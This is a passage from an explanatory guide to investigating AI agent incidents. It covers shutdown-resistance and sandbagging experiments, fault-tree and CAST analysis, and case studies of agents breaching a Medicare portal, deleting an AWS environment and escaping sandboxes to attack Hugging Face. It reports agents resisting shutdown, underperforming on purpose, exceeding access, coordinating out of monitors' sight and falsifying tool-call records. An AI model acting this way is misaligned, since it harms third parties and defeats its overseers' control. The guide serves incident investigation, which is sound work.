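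R1's reasoning suggested that the model was trying to stay consistent with a previous instance of itself. The researchers tested this by repeatedly resampling to remove sentences about that instance, which lowered the deception rate from 46.9% to 33.0%. The stated reason contributed to the deception, but most of the deception still occurred without it.

### A re-examination of shutdown resistance

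Conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that resembles a drive to survive. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined this behaviour, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to run a command to get each problem and submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, it received a message that running it again would shut the machine down. Obeying the instruction to continue would therefore prevent it from submitting any answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command again at once, so even a brief look at the files counted as non-compliance. They ran each version 1,000 times:

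| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

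The model's reasoning text had suggested which explanation to test. When the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version.

These results are strong evidence against a drive for survival that overrides clear instructions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for Gemini's rate of non-compliance extends only to 0.4%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the results don't rule out a weaker preference for survival. The threat of being wiped appeared only alongside the clarified instructions, which already produced full compliance. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test.

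The model may also have recognised that the setting was artificial. In 33% of non-compliant runs with the original instructions, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% for the smaller number of non-compliant runs that followed an advance warning.

A reader of the post proposed another explanation. On this account, the model reasons that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and it resists unless an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. One of the investigators replied that this is a narrow response to one assigned task, not evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The reader thought even a narrow response was dangerous, because almost any task gives a model the same reason to avoid shutdown. Every result in the table fits both accounts. They differ on what the behaviour implies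 for other situations, which this experiment did not test.

Clear instructions do not always prevent shutdown resistance, either. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 runs with 13 models for Palisade. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Ambiguity may explain Gemini's behaviour in DeepMind's version of the test, but it does not explain shutdown resistance in general. The paper also links the sabotage to finishing the task.

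For the split invoice, a rule against splitting would be a similarly limited test, because an obedient model would stop whatever its reason had been. The following changes separate the three explanations better:

| Change in the reruns | If the agent was avoiding review | If it was saving time | If it misread the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk confirms within a second instead of a day | Splitting continues | Splitting stops | Splitting continues |
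| The instructions state that the bank accepts larger payments after confirmation | Splitting continues | Splitting continues | Splitting stops |
| The clerk reviews payments of every size and takes a day each time | Splitting stops | Splitting stops | Splitting continues |

Real results may be less clear, since several motives can act at once. The investigator should also read the reasoning in the reruns to check that the agent understood each change as intended. Aditya and Gerson rarely got a change right on the first attempt.

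Their study of deliberate underperformance shows how hard it is to change only one thing at a time. A document given to DeepSeek R1 stated that a score above 50% in arithmetic would lead to training that removed abilities. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs, but its reasoning suggested confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. Edits that clarified the user's wishes reduced the rate to 4.2%. The drop is good evidence of confusion, but the edits also made the document longer or moved the threat to a less prominent place, which might have weakened the threat's effect. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar drop, from 31.6% to zero. Aditya and Gerson were less confident about that result because they could not read o3's full reasoning.

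### Measuring what happens inside the model

A model may settle on an action before it writes any reasons for it. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a small program trained to predict a later action from the model's internal activity. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies this method to find an internal signal associated with decisions about using tools before the reasoning begins. It then suppresses or adds the signal and examines how the reasoning changes. Changing the signal is essential because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

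In the invoice case, such a signal might show that the payer agent was already likely to make two payments when it started to write about the bank's opening hours. The reasoning would then look more like a justification than a cause. But the signal would not show whether the agent was trying to avoid review or save time.

This work requires the model's weights, which usually only the provider has. An investigator without the weights can use a weaker method if they can see the probabilities of the model's next words. In the secret-number test, Aditya and Gerson measured how likely Kimi K2 Thinking was to follow each paragraph with "But maybe we can cheat". In one group of runs, this probability rose within the first ten paragraphs, and about 80% of those runs ended in cheating. In the rest, it fell and the model rarely cheated.

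When the model's initial reasoning discussed cheating, it typically did so 88% of the way through. An investigator who looked only at that passage would have thought the model decided later than it did. When rerun from one opening paragraph, the model cheated in 65% of runs, compared with 38% from another, which suggests that the opening partly determined whether it cheated.

### Tracing a tendency to training

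Before blaming training, the investigator should check the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in Grok's system prompt. If a tendency persists under neutral instructions, the provider can look for its origin in three ways.

**Searching training runs for precursors.** A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit flaws in how its results are scored, which researchers call reward hacking. If training rewarded the payer agent's model for every completed payment, the model might have learned to get around checks. The provider can search old training runs for split payments or skipped approvals that earned a high score. Early examples may be too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

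EleutherAI, a research group, developed a way to look for such rare behaviour. It trains a copy of the model on examples of the exploit, has the copy write reasoning that leads towards it, and gives the opening of that reasoning to the original model. The original then produces the exploit more often, and importance sampling corrects for the artificial start. In its general form, the estimated rate is the average of

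(P(r)/Q(r)) × P(exploit | r)

where r is the borrowed reasoning, P(r) is its probability under the original model, and Q(r) is its probability under the copy. If the original were a thousand times less likely than the copy to write r, an exploit that always followed r would count as one in a thousand. Early in training, the method underestimates the true rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate does not show that the tendency was absent.

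**Comparing checkpoints.** Providers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The investigator can replay the $18,800 invoice on each one. If the agent splits it in 2 of 100 runs before a certain stage of training and 40 of 100 afterwards, something in that stage probably contributed. The earlier version may also have split it less often because it couldn't work out how, so the investigator should check that it can split a payment when told to. A deployer without access to checkpoints can compare public releases of the model, but those usually differ in many ways at once.

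The most direct way to test whether suspect training examples caused the behavior is to retrain the model twice from the checkpoint before the suspect stage, once with those examples and once with harmless replacements, keeping everything else the same. If only the model trained on the suspect examples splits invoices, the examples caused the tendency. The provider should repeat both versions with different random seeds, since training varies by chance. Several changes may cause a problem only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of GPT-4o's flattery. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight versions.

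Further training can also give a clue to why a model acted as it did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After it trained them to remember better, they stayed within their instructions for longer. This suggests that forgetting is one cause of unwanted actions, although the training may have changed other things too. An investigator should therefore check whether the confirmation rule was still in the payer agent's context, and how long ago the agent had read it, before concluding that the agent ignored the rule.

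### When "the model intended it" is a warranted finding

An investigator can reasonably say that a model intended an outcome if the outcome explains why the model acted. That is the case when the model acts if doing so would produce the outcome, stops if it would not, and tends to find another method if the first is blocked. This is a claim about the model's behaviour, and legal intent is a separate question.

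For the split invoice, a finding that the agent intended to avoid review would need the following support:

- The investigator has ruled out outside text, software faults and unclear instructions.
- Splitting rises and falls with whether it avoids review, by more than chance would explain.
- A second kind of evidence agrees, such as a fall in splitting when the investigator resamples away the plan to avoid confirmation.
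- The explanation correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in a new situation, for example that it will leave an invoice whole but hold it until a day when nobody reviews payments.

Investigators cannot look up a model's true motive to check their explanation, so *Model Incrimination* (2026), the paper version of Aditya and Gerson's work, relies on agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. It also uses predictions to test explanations. Using both methods, it attributes Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts to a general tendency to choose the option that takes less effort.

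The researchers found it harder to establish whether the model treated those shortcuts as contrary to the user's wishes. They saw no sign that it did, but flaws in the available tests limited their confidence. Similarly, the evidence might show that the agent split the invoice to avoid review without showing that it recognised that the company would forbid this.

An investigator cannot establish intent from one transcript, one incriminating sentence or a later confession. A high rate of splitting is not enough by itself either, because all three explanations predict it. If the investigator can no longer run the model, the report should describe the act and list the explanations that remain open. The same applies to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Whichever explanation is right, the company can still prevent a repetition by applying the $10,000 limit to the total of each invoice.

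## Finding the causes in design and organisation

Applying the $10,000 limit to whole invoices changes the company's rules, so the fix would still work if the company switched models. A company that stops investigating at the failing step tends to repair only that step. After the $9,400 fraud, it might tell the reader agent to ignore bank details in hidden text. The next false account number could arrive in a visible letter or through another agent, and the shared memory and the waiver would still let it through.

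Safety engineers have methods for finding such conditions. Three of them suit agent incidents: fault trees, the five whys and CAST.

### Fault-tree analysis

A fault tree starts from the loss and works down to the conditions that could have combined to produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the control system of the Minuteman missile. An investigator can build one in four steps:

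1. State the loss precisely.
2. Write its immediate conditions underneath. Join them with an AND gate if the loss needs all of them, or an OR gate if any one is enough.
3. Do the same for each condition, until every branch ends in something that someone can check and change.
4. List the smallest sets of conditions that are sufficient for the loss. Engineers call these minimal cut sets.

For the $9,400 payment, the tree might look like this:

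```
Money goes to the fraudster's account                      [AND]
|-- A false account number is in the shared memory         [AND]
|   |-- 1. Any agent may write bank details there
|   `-- Outside text misleads the reader agent             [OR]
|       |-- 2. The agent follows a hidden instruction
|       `-- 3. The agent believes a forged letter
|-- 4. The payer agent uses the number without checking it
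`-- Nobody effectively confirms the payment                [OR]
    |-- 5. The waiver below $10,000 applies
    |-- 6. The checker agent skips a required confirmation
    `-- 7. The clerk clicks "yes" without phoning
```

With ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR, the loss occurs when

c₁ ∧ c₄ ∧ (c₂ ∨ c₃) ∧ (c₅ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₇)

Every minimal cut set contains conditions 1 and 4, one of the two ways to mislead the reader agent, and one of the three ways for confirmation to fail. That makes six sets. The incident itself was the set {1, 2, 4, 5}. The tree also shows how many of the six each repair would leave open:

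| Repair | Condition removed | Sets left |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out hidden instructions | 2 | 3 |
| End the waiver | 5 | 4 |
| Let only a supplier-records agent write bank details | 1 | 0 |
| Have the payer agent compare the number with a verified record | 4 | 0 |

Ending the waiver blocks only two sets, although it looked like a good candidate for the root cause. In the invented replays, if the check had been restored but the clerk had phoned the supplier only half the time, 56% of runs would still have ended in a loss.

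That figure assumes that the checker agent and the clerk fail independently, but a persuasive email could mislead both. Two agents are even more likely to be misled together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the case where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. If the reader and checker agents run on one model, the checker adds less protection than the tree suggests.

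A fault tree contains only what its author thought of. Someone who never considered a forged letter would have left out condition 3 and overrated the filter for hidden text. The tree also doesn't show the order of events or why the company accepted conditions 1, 4 and 5.

### The five whys

The five whys, a method from Toyota's factories, looks for that explanation. The investigator asks why the loss happened, then why the answer was true, and so on. The number five is only a guide. For the invented payment, one chain could be:

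1. Why did the money go to the fraudster? The payer agent used a false number from the shared memory.
2. Why was the number there? The reader agent copied it from an email.
3. Why could the reader agent write bank details? All four agents had full access to the memory.
4. Why did they have it? That was the framework's default, and the deployer kept it.
5. Why did the deployer keep it? Nobody had the job of reviewing the agents' permissions before launch.

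The method takes an hour and needs no training, and here it leads to a condition that affects every agent the company deploys. Its weakness is that it follows a single line of questions, so two investigators can arrive at different "root causes" and both be right. If the second question had been why nobody stopped the payment, the chain would have led to the waiver and the manager who approved it, without reaching the memory.

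Investigators can reduce this problem by supporting each answer with evidence, such as the configuration file for the fourth answer above. They should also follow every true answer when a question has several, and a fault tree helps to show where the chain branches. An answer such as "the manager was careless" does not explain why the decision looked sensible at the time, so the investigator should ask another question.

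### CAST

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, for accidents in which no single part need have broken. It treats safety as a matter of control. Each controller, whether a person, a program or a department, acts on something below it, receives feedback, and relies on a picture of how things stand. Accidents happen when the control is missing or late, or when the picture is wrong. An investigator applies it as follows:

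1. Define the loss and the rule that should have prevented it, for example "money goes only to accounts that the supplier has confirmed".
2. Draw the control structure, from the agents up to managers, vendors and regulators, with the orders that go down and the feedback that comes up.
3. For each controller, record its responsibilities, what it did, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable.
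4. Look for weaknesses that affect several controllers, such as poor communication, pressure to save time, or changes that nobody reassessed.
5. Recommend changes, give each an owner, and arrange feedback that will show whether it works.

Suppose the manager had waived the second check on small payments when clerks still typed in every payment. The check added little then, because a clerk might have noticed a strange account number. When agents replaced the clerks, the waiver stayed, and the manager's understanding of how payments were checked became wrong. A trace or replay of the payment would not reveal this, because the manager made the decision before the agent system existed.

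CAST suits agent systems because, as Reid and colleagues put it, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". However, it does not give probabilities or rank the causes, and it can produce a long list of recommendations. It also requires interviews and internal documents that an outside investigator may never get. Sidhu and colleagues list the records worth keeping for this kind of investigation, including changes made after deployment, registers of assumed risks, and the routes for approving or escalating a decision.

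Official investigators have already looked for organisational causes in AI cases, though under other names. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the 2018 Uber test-car crash on the safety driver's inattention, but it also faulted the company's risk assessment, supervision of drivers and safety culture. The press and government accounts of two more recent incidents, at Australia's health insurer and at Amazon, don't include a fault tree or a CAST analysis, but they have enough facts to begin one.

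### The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, meant only for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, the model was supposed to use published statistics and had difficulty finding them. Gibson (2026) reproduces the statement at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

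Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia. It found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote at least one of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual medical records.

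Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in San Francisco. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which conflicts with every other account and is probably a mistake.

Sources also differ on when OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI said it did so in mid-August, during a review of old runs that began after July's Hugging Face intrusion. The tabled documents show its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives mid-August in one passage and July in another. The July date may come from confusing the discovery with the intrusion that prompted the review. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI knew by 12 August and may have known earlier.

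OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address where members of the public report security flaws. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put the gap since the breach at 84 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. That count runs from an American date to an Australian one, and on a single clock the gap was just under 83 days. Splitting it up is more informative than the total:

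| Interval | Length | What the delay reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | No alarm at either organisation led anyone to the breach |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | OpenAI put a complete account ahead of an early warning |
| Email to first reading, 11 September | 35.5 hours | An urgent notice waited among public tip-offs |
| First reading to confirmation of the flaw, 15 September | 4 days | The agency did not start validating it until after the weekend |
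| Confirmation to first request for details, 22 September | 7 days | The agency was slow to use the sender's knowledge |

The longest delay is the most worrying. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI found it only by reviewing what the tabled documents describe as billions of runs. Automated detection is unreliable elsewhere too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

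OpenAI chose to wait the 29 days because, Kwon told the hearing, it wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. Its staff also treated the breach as a technical issue, as The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports, which helps to explain why OpenAI used the public mailbox. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's server is right to check the details first and then write to the published address. OpenAI did much the same, but its own agent had already exploited the flaw, so Services Australia needed to look for damage as well as fix the flaw.

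The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September, 18 days later, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left exposed passwords or keys in use. An earlier warning would also have had gaps, but OpenAI could have acknowledged them and advised the agency to replace its keys as a precaution.

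On the Australian side, staff swept the mailbox once a day, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said it attracted hoaxes. A daily sweep should leave a message unread for at most about 24 hours. The email went unread for 35.5 hours, so Thursday's sweep seems to have missed it or not taken place. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The email had offered a briefing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the Guardian, says the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. KBIA reports that the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until officials held a briefing that day.

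A CAST analysis would place these failures in one control structure. OpenAI's staff thought they were reporting a flaw, while the agency's staff thought the mailbox held tips of doubtful value. Each side's routine made sense on its own. But AI developers had no agreed channel for telling a government that one of their agents had broken in, and nobody on either side had the job of creating one.

Investigators who stopped at the faulty server would also have missed how widespread the problem was. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended. In Victoria, they found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The incidents all involved agents that had live internet access and treated refusals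 as obstacles, and closing one portal changes neither the access nor the behaviour.

Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data, and the government started its own review of how its agencies had failed to detect the breach and whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI restricted its test networks, extended its monitoring and paused tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had added safeguards. It also began to notify affected organisations before it had the full facts, and alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is encouraging, but one prompt notice is little evidence that later ones will be prompt too.

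### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025 part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. The Financial Times later linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and Amazon published a rebuttal. Reports such as The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* brought the newspaper's account to a wider audience.

| | The Financial Times' account | Amazon's account |
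|---|---|---|
| What stopped | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Immediate event | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Not described |
| Cause | An error involving an AI tool | User error: a role with misconfigured access |
| Other outages | At least one more | A second event affecting AWS is "entirely false" |

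The two sides agree that the outage happened and affected only one service. They disagree less about Kiro's part than the headlines suggest. According to Gizmodo, Amazon told the newspaper that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", which in effect accepts that one was. The detail about deleting the environment comes from four unnamed people. Amazon reviews such events in a process called Correction of Error, whose standard template includes the five whys. Outsiders cannot see how far the questions went because Amazon never released its internal report on the cause, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes.

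If both accounts are accurate, a fault tree reconciles them. The outage required three conditions together, joined by an AND gate: the agent chose a destructive action, the role it worked under allowed that action, and nobody had to approve it first. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* reports that the engineer could deploy changes without additional approval. Removing any one condition would have prevented the outage, so each passes the but-for test. "User error" refers to the access setting and "AI error" to the agent's choice.

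How much the agent mattered depends on how often agents and engineers make the same error. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and Gizmodo replies that although a person could have made the error, an agent did. Amazon's point is true, but without error rates, neither point settles how much the agent mattered. If, to use invented figures, an agent deletes a working environment in one of 200 such tasks and an engineer in one of 2,000, the same loose permission leads to ten times as many outages when the agent does the work. Amazon could measure the actual rates by giving both the same tasks in a test environment.

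The label can affect how a company responds. A company that blames "user error" might retrain an engineer and give the agent more work. One that blames "AI error" might replace the agent and leave the role open to the next tool. The label also affects whether the event enters statistics on AI incidents, so a company that sells a coding agent has a reason to prefer "user error". Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a fix that fits neither label well because it guards against bad decisions by both people and agents. This organisational change is a better guide to the root cause than either side's wording.

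### When to stop asking why

Every cause has an earlier cause, so an investigator needs a rule for when to stop asking why. A workable rule is to continue until the answer is a condition that someone the inquiry can influence is able to change, and whose removal would prevent other incidents as well as this one. The investigator should then ask once more, to learn why that condition seemed acceptable. The investigator can stop when there is no evidence for a further answer or when a further answer would not change any repair. Before closing the case, the investigator should also check that the repairs block every minimal cut set in the fault tree.

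In the purchasing case, the answer to the fifth why was that nobody was required to review the agents' permissions. The company can give someone that job. Asking why once more might reveal that managers had launched the system in a hurry to cut costs, which would justify making the review a condition of launch. Asking why the company wanted to cut costs would change nothing, so the inquiry can stop before that question.

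Under the same rule, different investigators stop at different points. Services Australia can change its server and its mailbox, but it cannot decide when a foreign developer must report a breach. Parliament can set that requirement, so its inquiry has reason to ask why OpenAI was free to wait. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome this.

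## A worked investigation: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while checking old runs after a larger incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI then investigated its own part and gave three outside researchers access to study how the agents had behaved. The three inquiries used different records and reached conflicting conclusions about why the agents broke in.

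### The intrusion in brief

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code, called the flag, as proof. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. But the agents shared Artifactory, a server from which they could install software. Some of them found ways to reach the internet through it and to leave messages on it for other agents.

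They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July they uploaded malicious datasets that got them into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report states that they ran their own code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

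### Reconstructing 17,600 actions by an unknown agent

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model. The model might have been a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without safeguards.

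The log held more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face used language models to analyze it. It first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the evidence consisted of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the evidence outside the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days.

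A company that wants this option has to choose and test such a model before an incident. The outside researchers at OpenAI later ran into the same filters, but OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters, which few victims of an attack could expect.

Hugging Face's own logs were only part of the evidence. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and launched the attack from there. While expelling them, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that sandbox. It matched the commands in those logs with events on its own platform and used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the encrypted material. The resulting timeline, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

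| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, keeping access and cleaning up |

Of the 17,600 actions, at least 28% took place before the break-in on 11 July, and most failed, as Fortune (2026) reports. The count leaves out anything the agents did elsewhere that Hugging Face could not recover. Hugging Face's summary refers to the attacker as "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that about 700 agents had taken part. Many agents working through one rented sandbox can look like a single attacker to the victim.

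The log was also full of misleading material. SANS describes agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. It concludes that rebuilding systems from clean copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That is good advice for restoring a service, and Hugging Face did rebuild the compromised machines. But with rebuilding alone, the company would not have learned whose data the agents had read and would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's records.

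### How the two companies found they had the same case

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its Artifactory servers, where agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. At that point, OpenAI saw no connection between this activity and Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders looked through files that the agents had stored in an outside account at a company OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the intrusion, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI says two credentials had already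 been revoked. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

None of these matches is conclusive by itself. Two unrelated intruders can steal the same credentials, and the login for the storage account had leaked online, so anyone might have used it. The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment. Two companies that had investigated separately had all three in their records, so coincidence was very unlikely. The agents' transcripts later confirmed the link.

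The identification depended on luck, although nobody had to recognise the model from its style or habits. OpenAI made the identification because of what its agents were doing to OpenAI's own servers on 19 July, and those actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, Hugging Face might still be looking for an unknown attacker.

### The warnings of 27 June and 5 July

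OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report describes two clear warnings after that.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected systematic probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

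Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. Responders investigating on 5 July found user accounts and add-on programs that the agents had created, which meant the agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. It then blocked the routes the agents had used, started a clean server, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and had regained internet access.

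OpenAI's response of 5 July repaired the server competently. OpenAI preserved evidence before rebuilding and told Artifactory's developer about the flaw. But it treated the agents' way in as the problem and did not address anything that had led them to look for one. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or what the agents' communication meant. Its responders had identified the board on 27 June, but that information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart.

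### Six days inside OpenAI

Three researchers conducted the outside inquiry: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

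They had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. From these they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

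The three visits show how much an investigator's conclusions can depend on which records the company hands over. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tested the selection by taking random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them a much larger set, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

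This time Wijk and colleagues could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, and they conclude that these agents wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is probably right, though a sample of 100 gives a 95% Wilson interval of 94.6% to 99.8%. Coverage of the agents' actions is lower, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts have gaps.

With the fuller set, the researchers corrected some basic misreadings. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they had taken it for a stage in a large project, but it was part of an agent's name. That agent had given other agents hundreds of assignments, so the researchers had missed one of the main organisers.

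They also had to rebuild the order of events, since the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also drew more heavily on stretches where known times were close together, so a dispute over which of two agents acted first would need better evidence.

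About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls, all apparently small tests. But OpenAI's report states that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

### The limits of the inquiry, and its authors' defence

OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The questions therefore did not cover the two missed warnings, although both occurred during the period. Only OpenAI has published an examination of its response.

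The researchers also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had attacked two companies, but it prevented the researchers from doing a counterfactual replay. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so OpenAI could still allow a replay.

OpenAI could remove anything from the report that was not already public. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the published report paraphrases many of the others. The report states at the start that, apart from the cuts it identifies, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One of those cuts concerns how the main model was trained and used, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether training caused the attack.

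Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that explanations looking only at the model are weak, because security, tools, identity and context all surround it. That criticism applies to the scope of this inquiry, because an account of 700 agents' reasoning can make the model look like the whole cause when an effective sandbox would have stopped all of them. Dubach also warns that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left. The same caution applies to the message board. The researchers saw no agent succeed in deleting a message, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide control of the machines that stored it.

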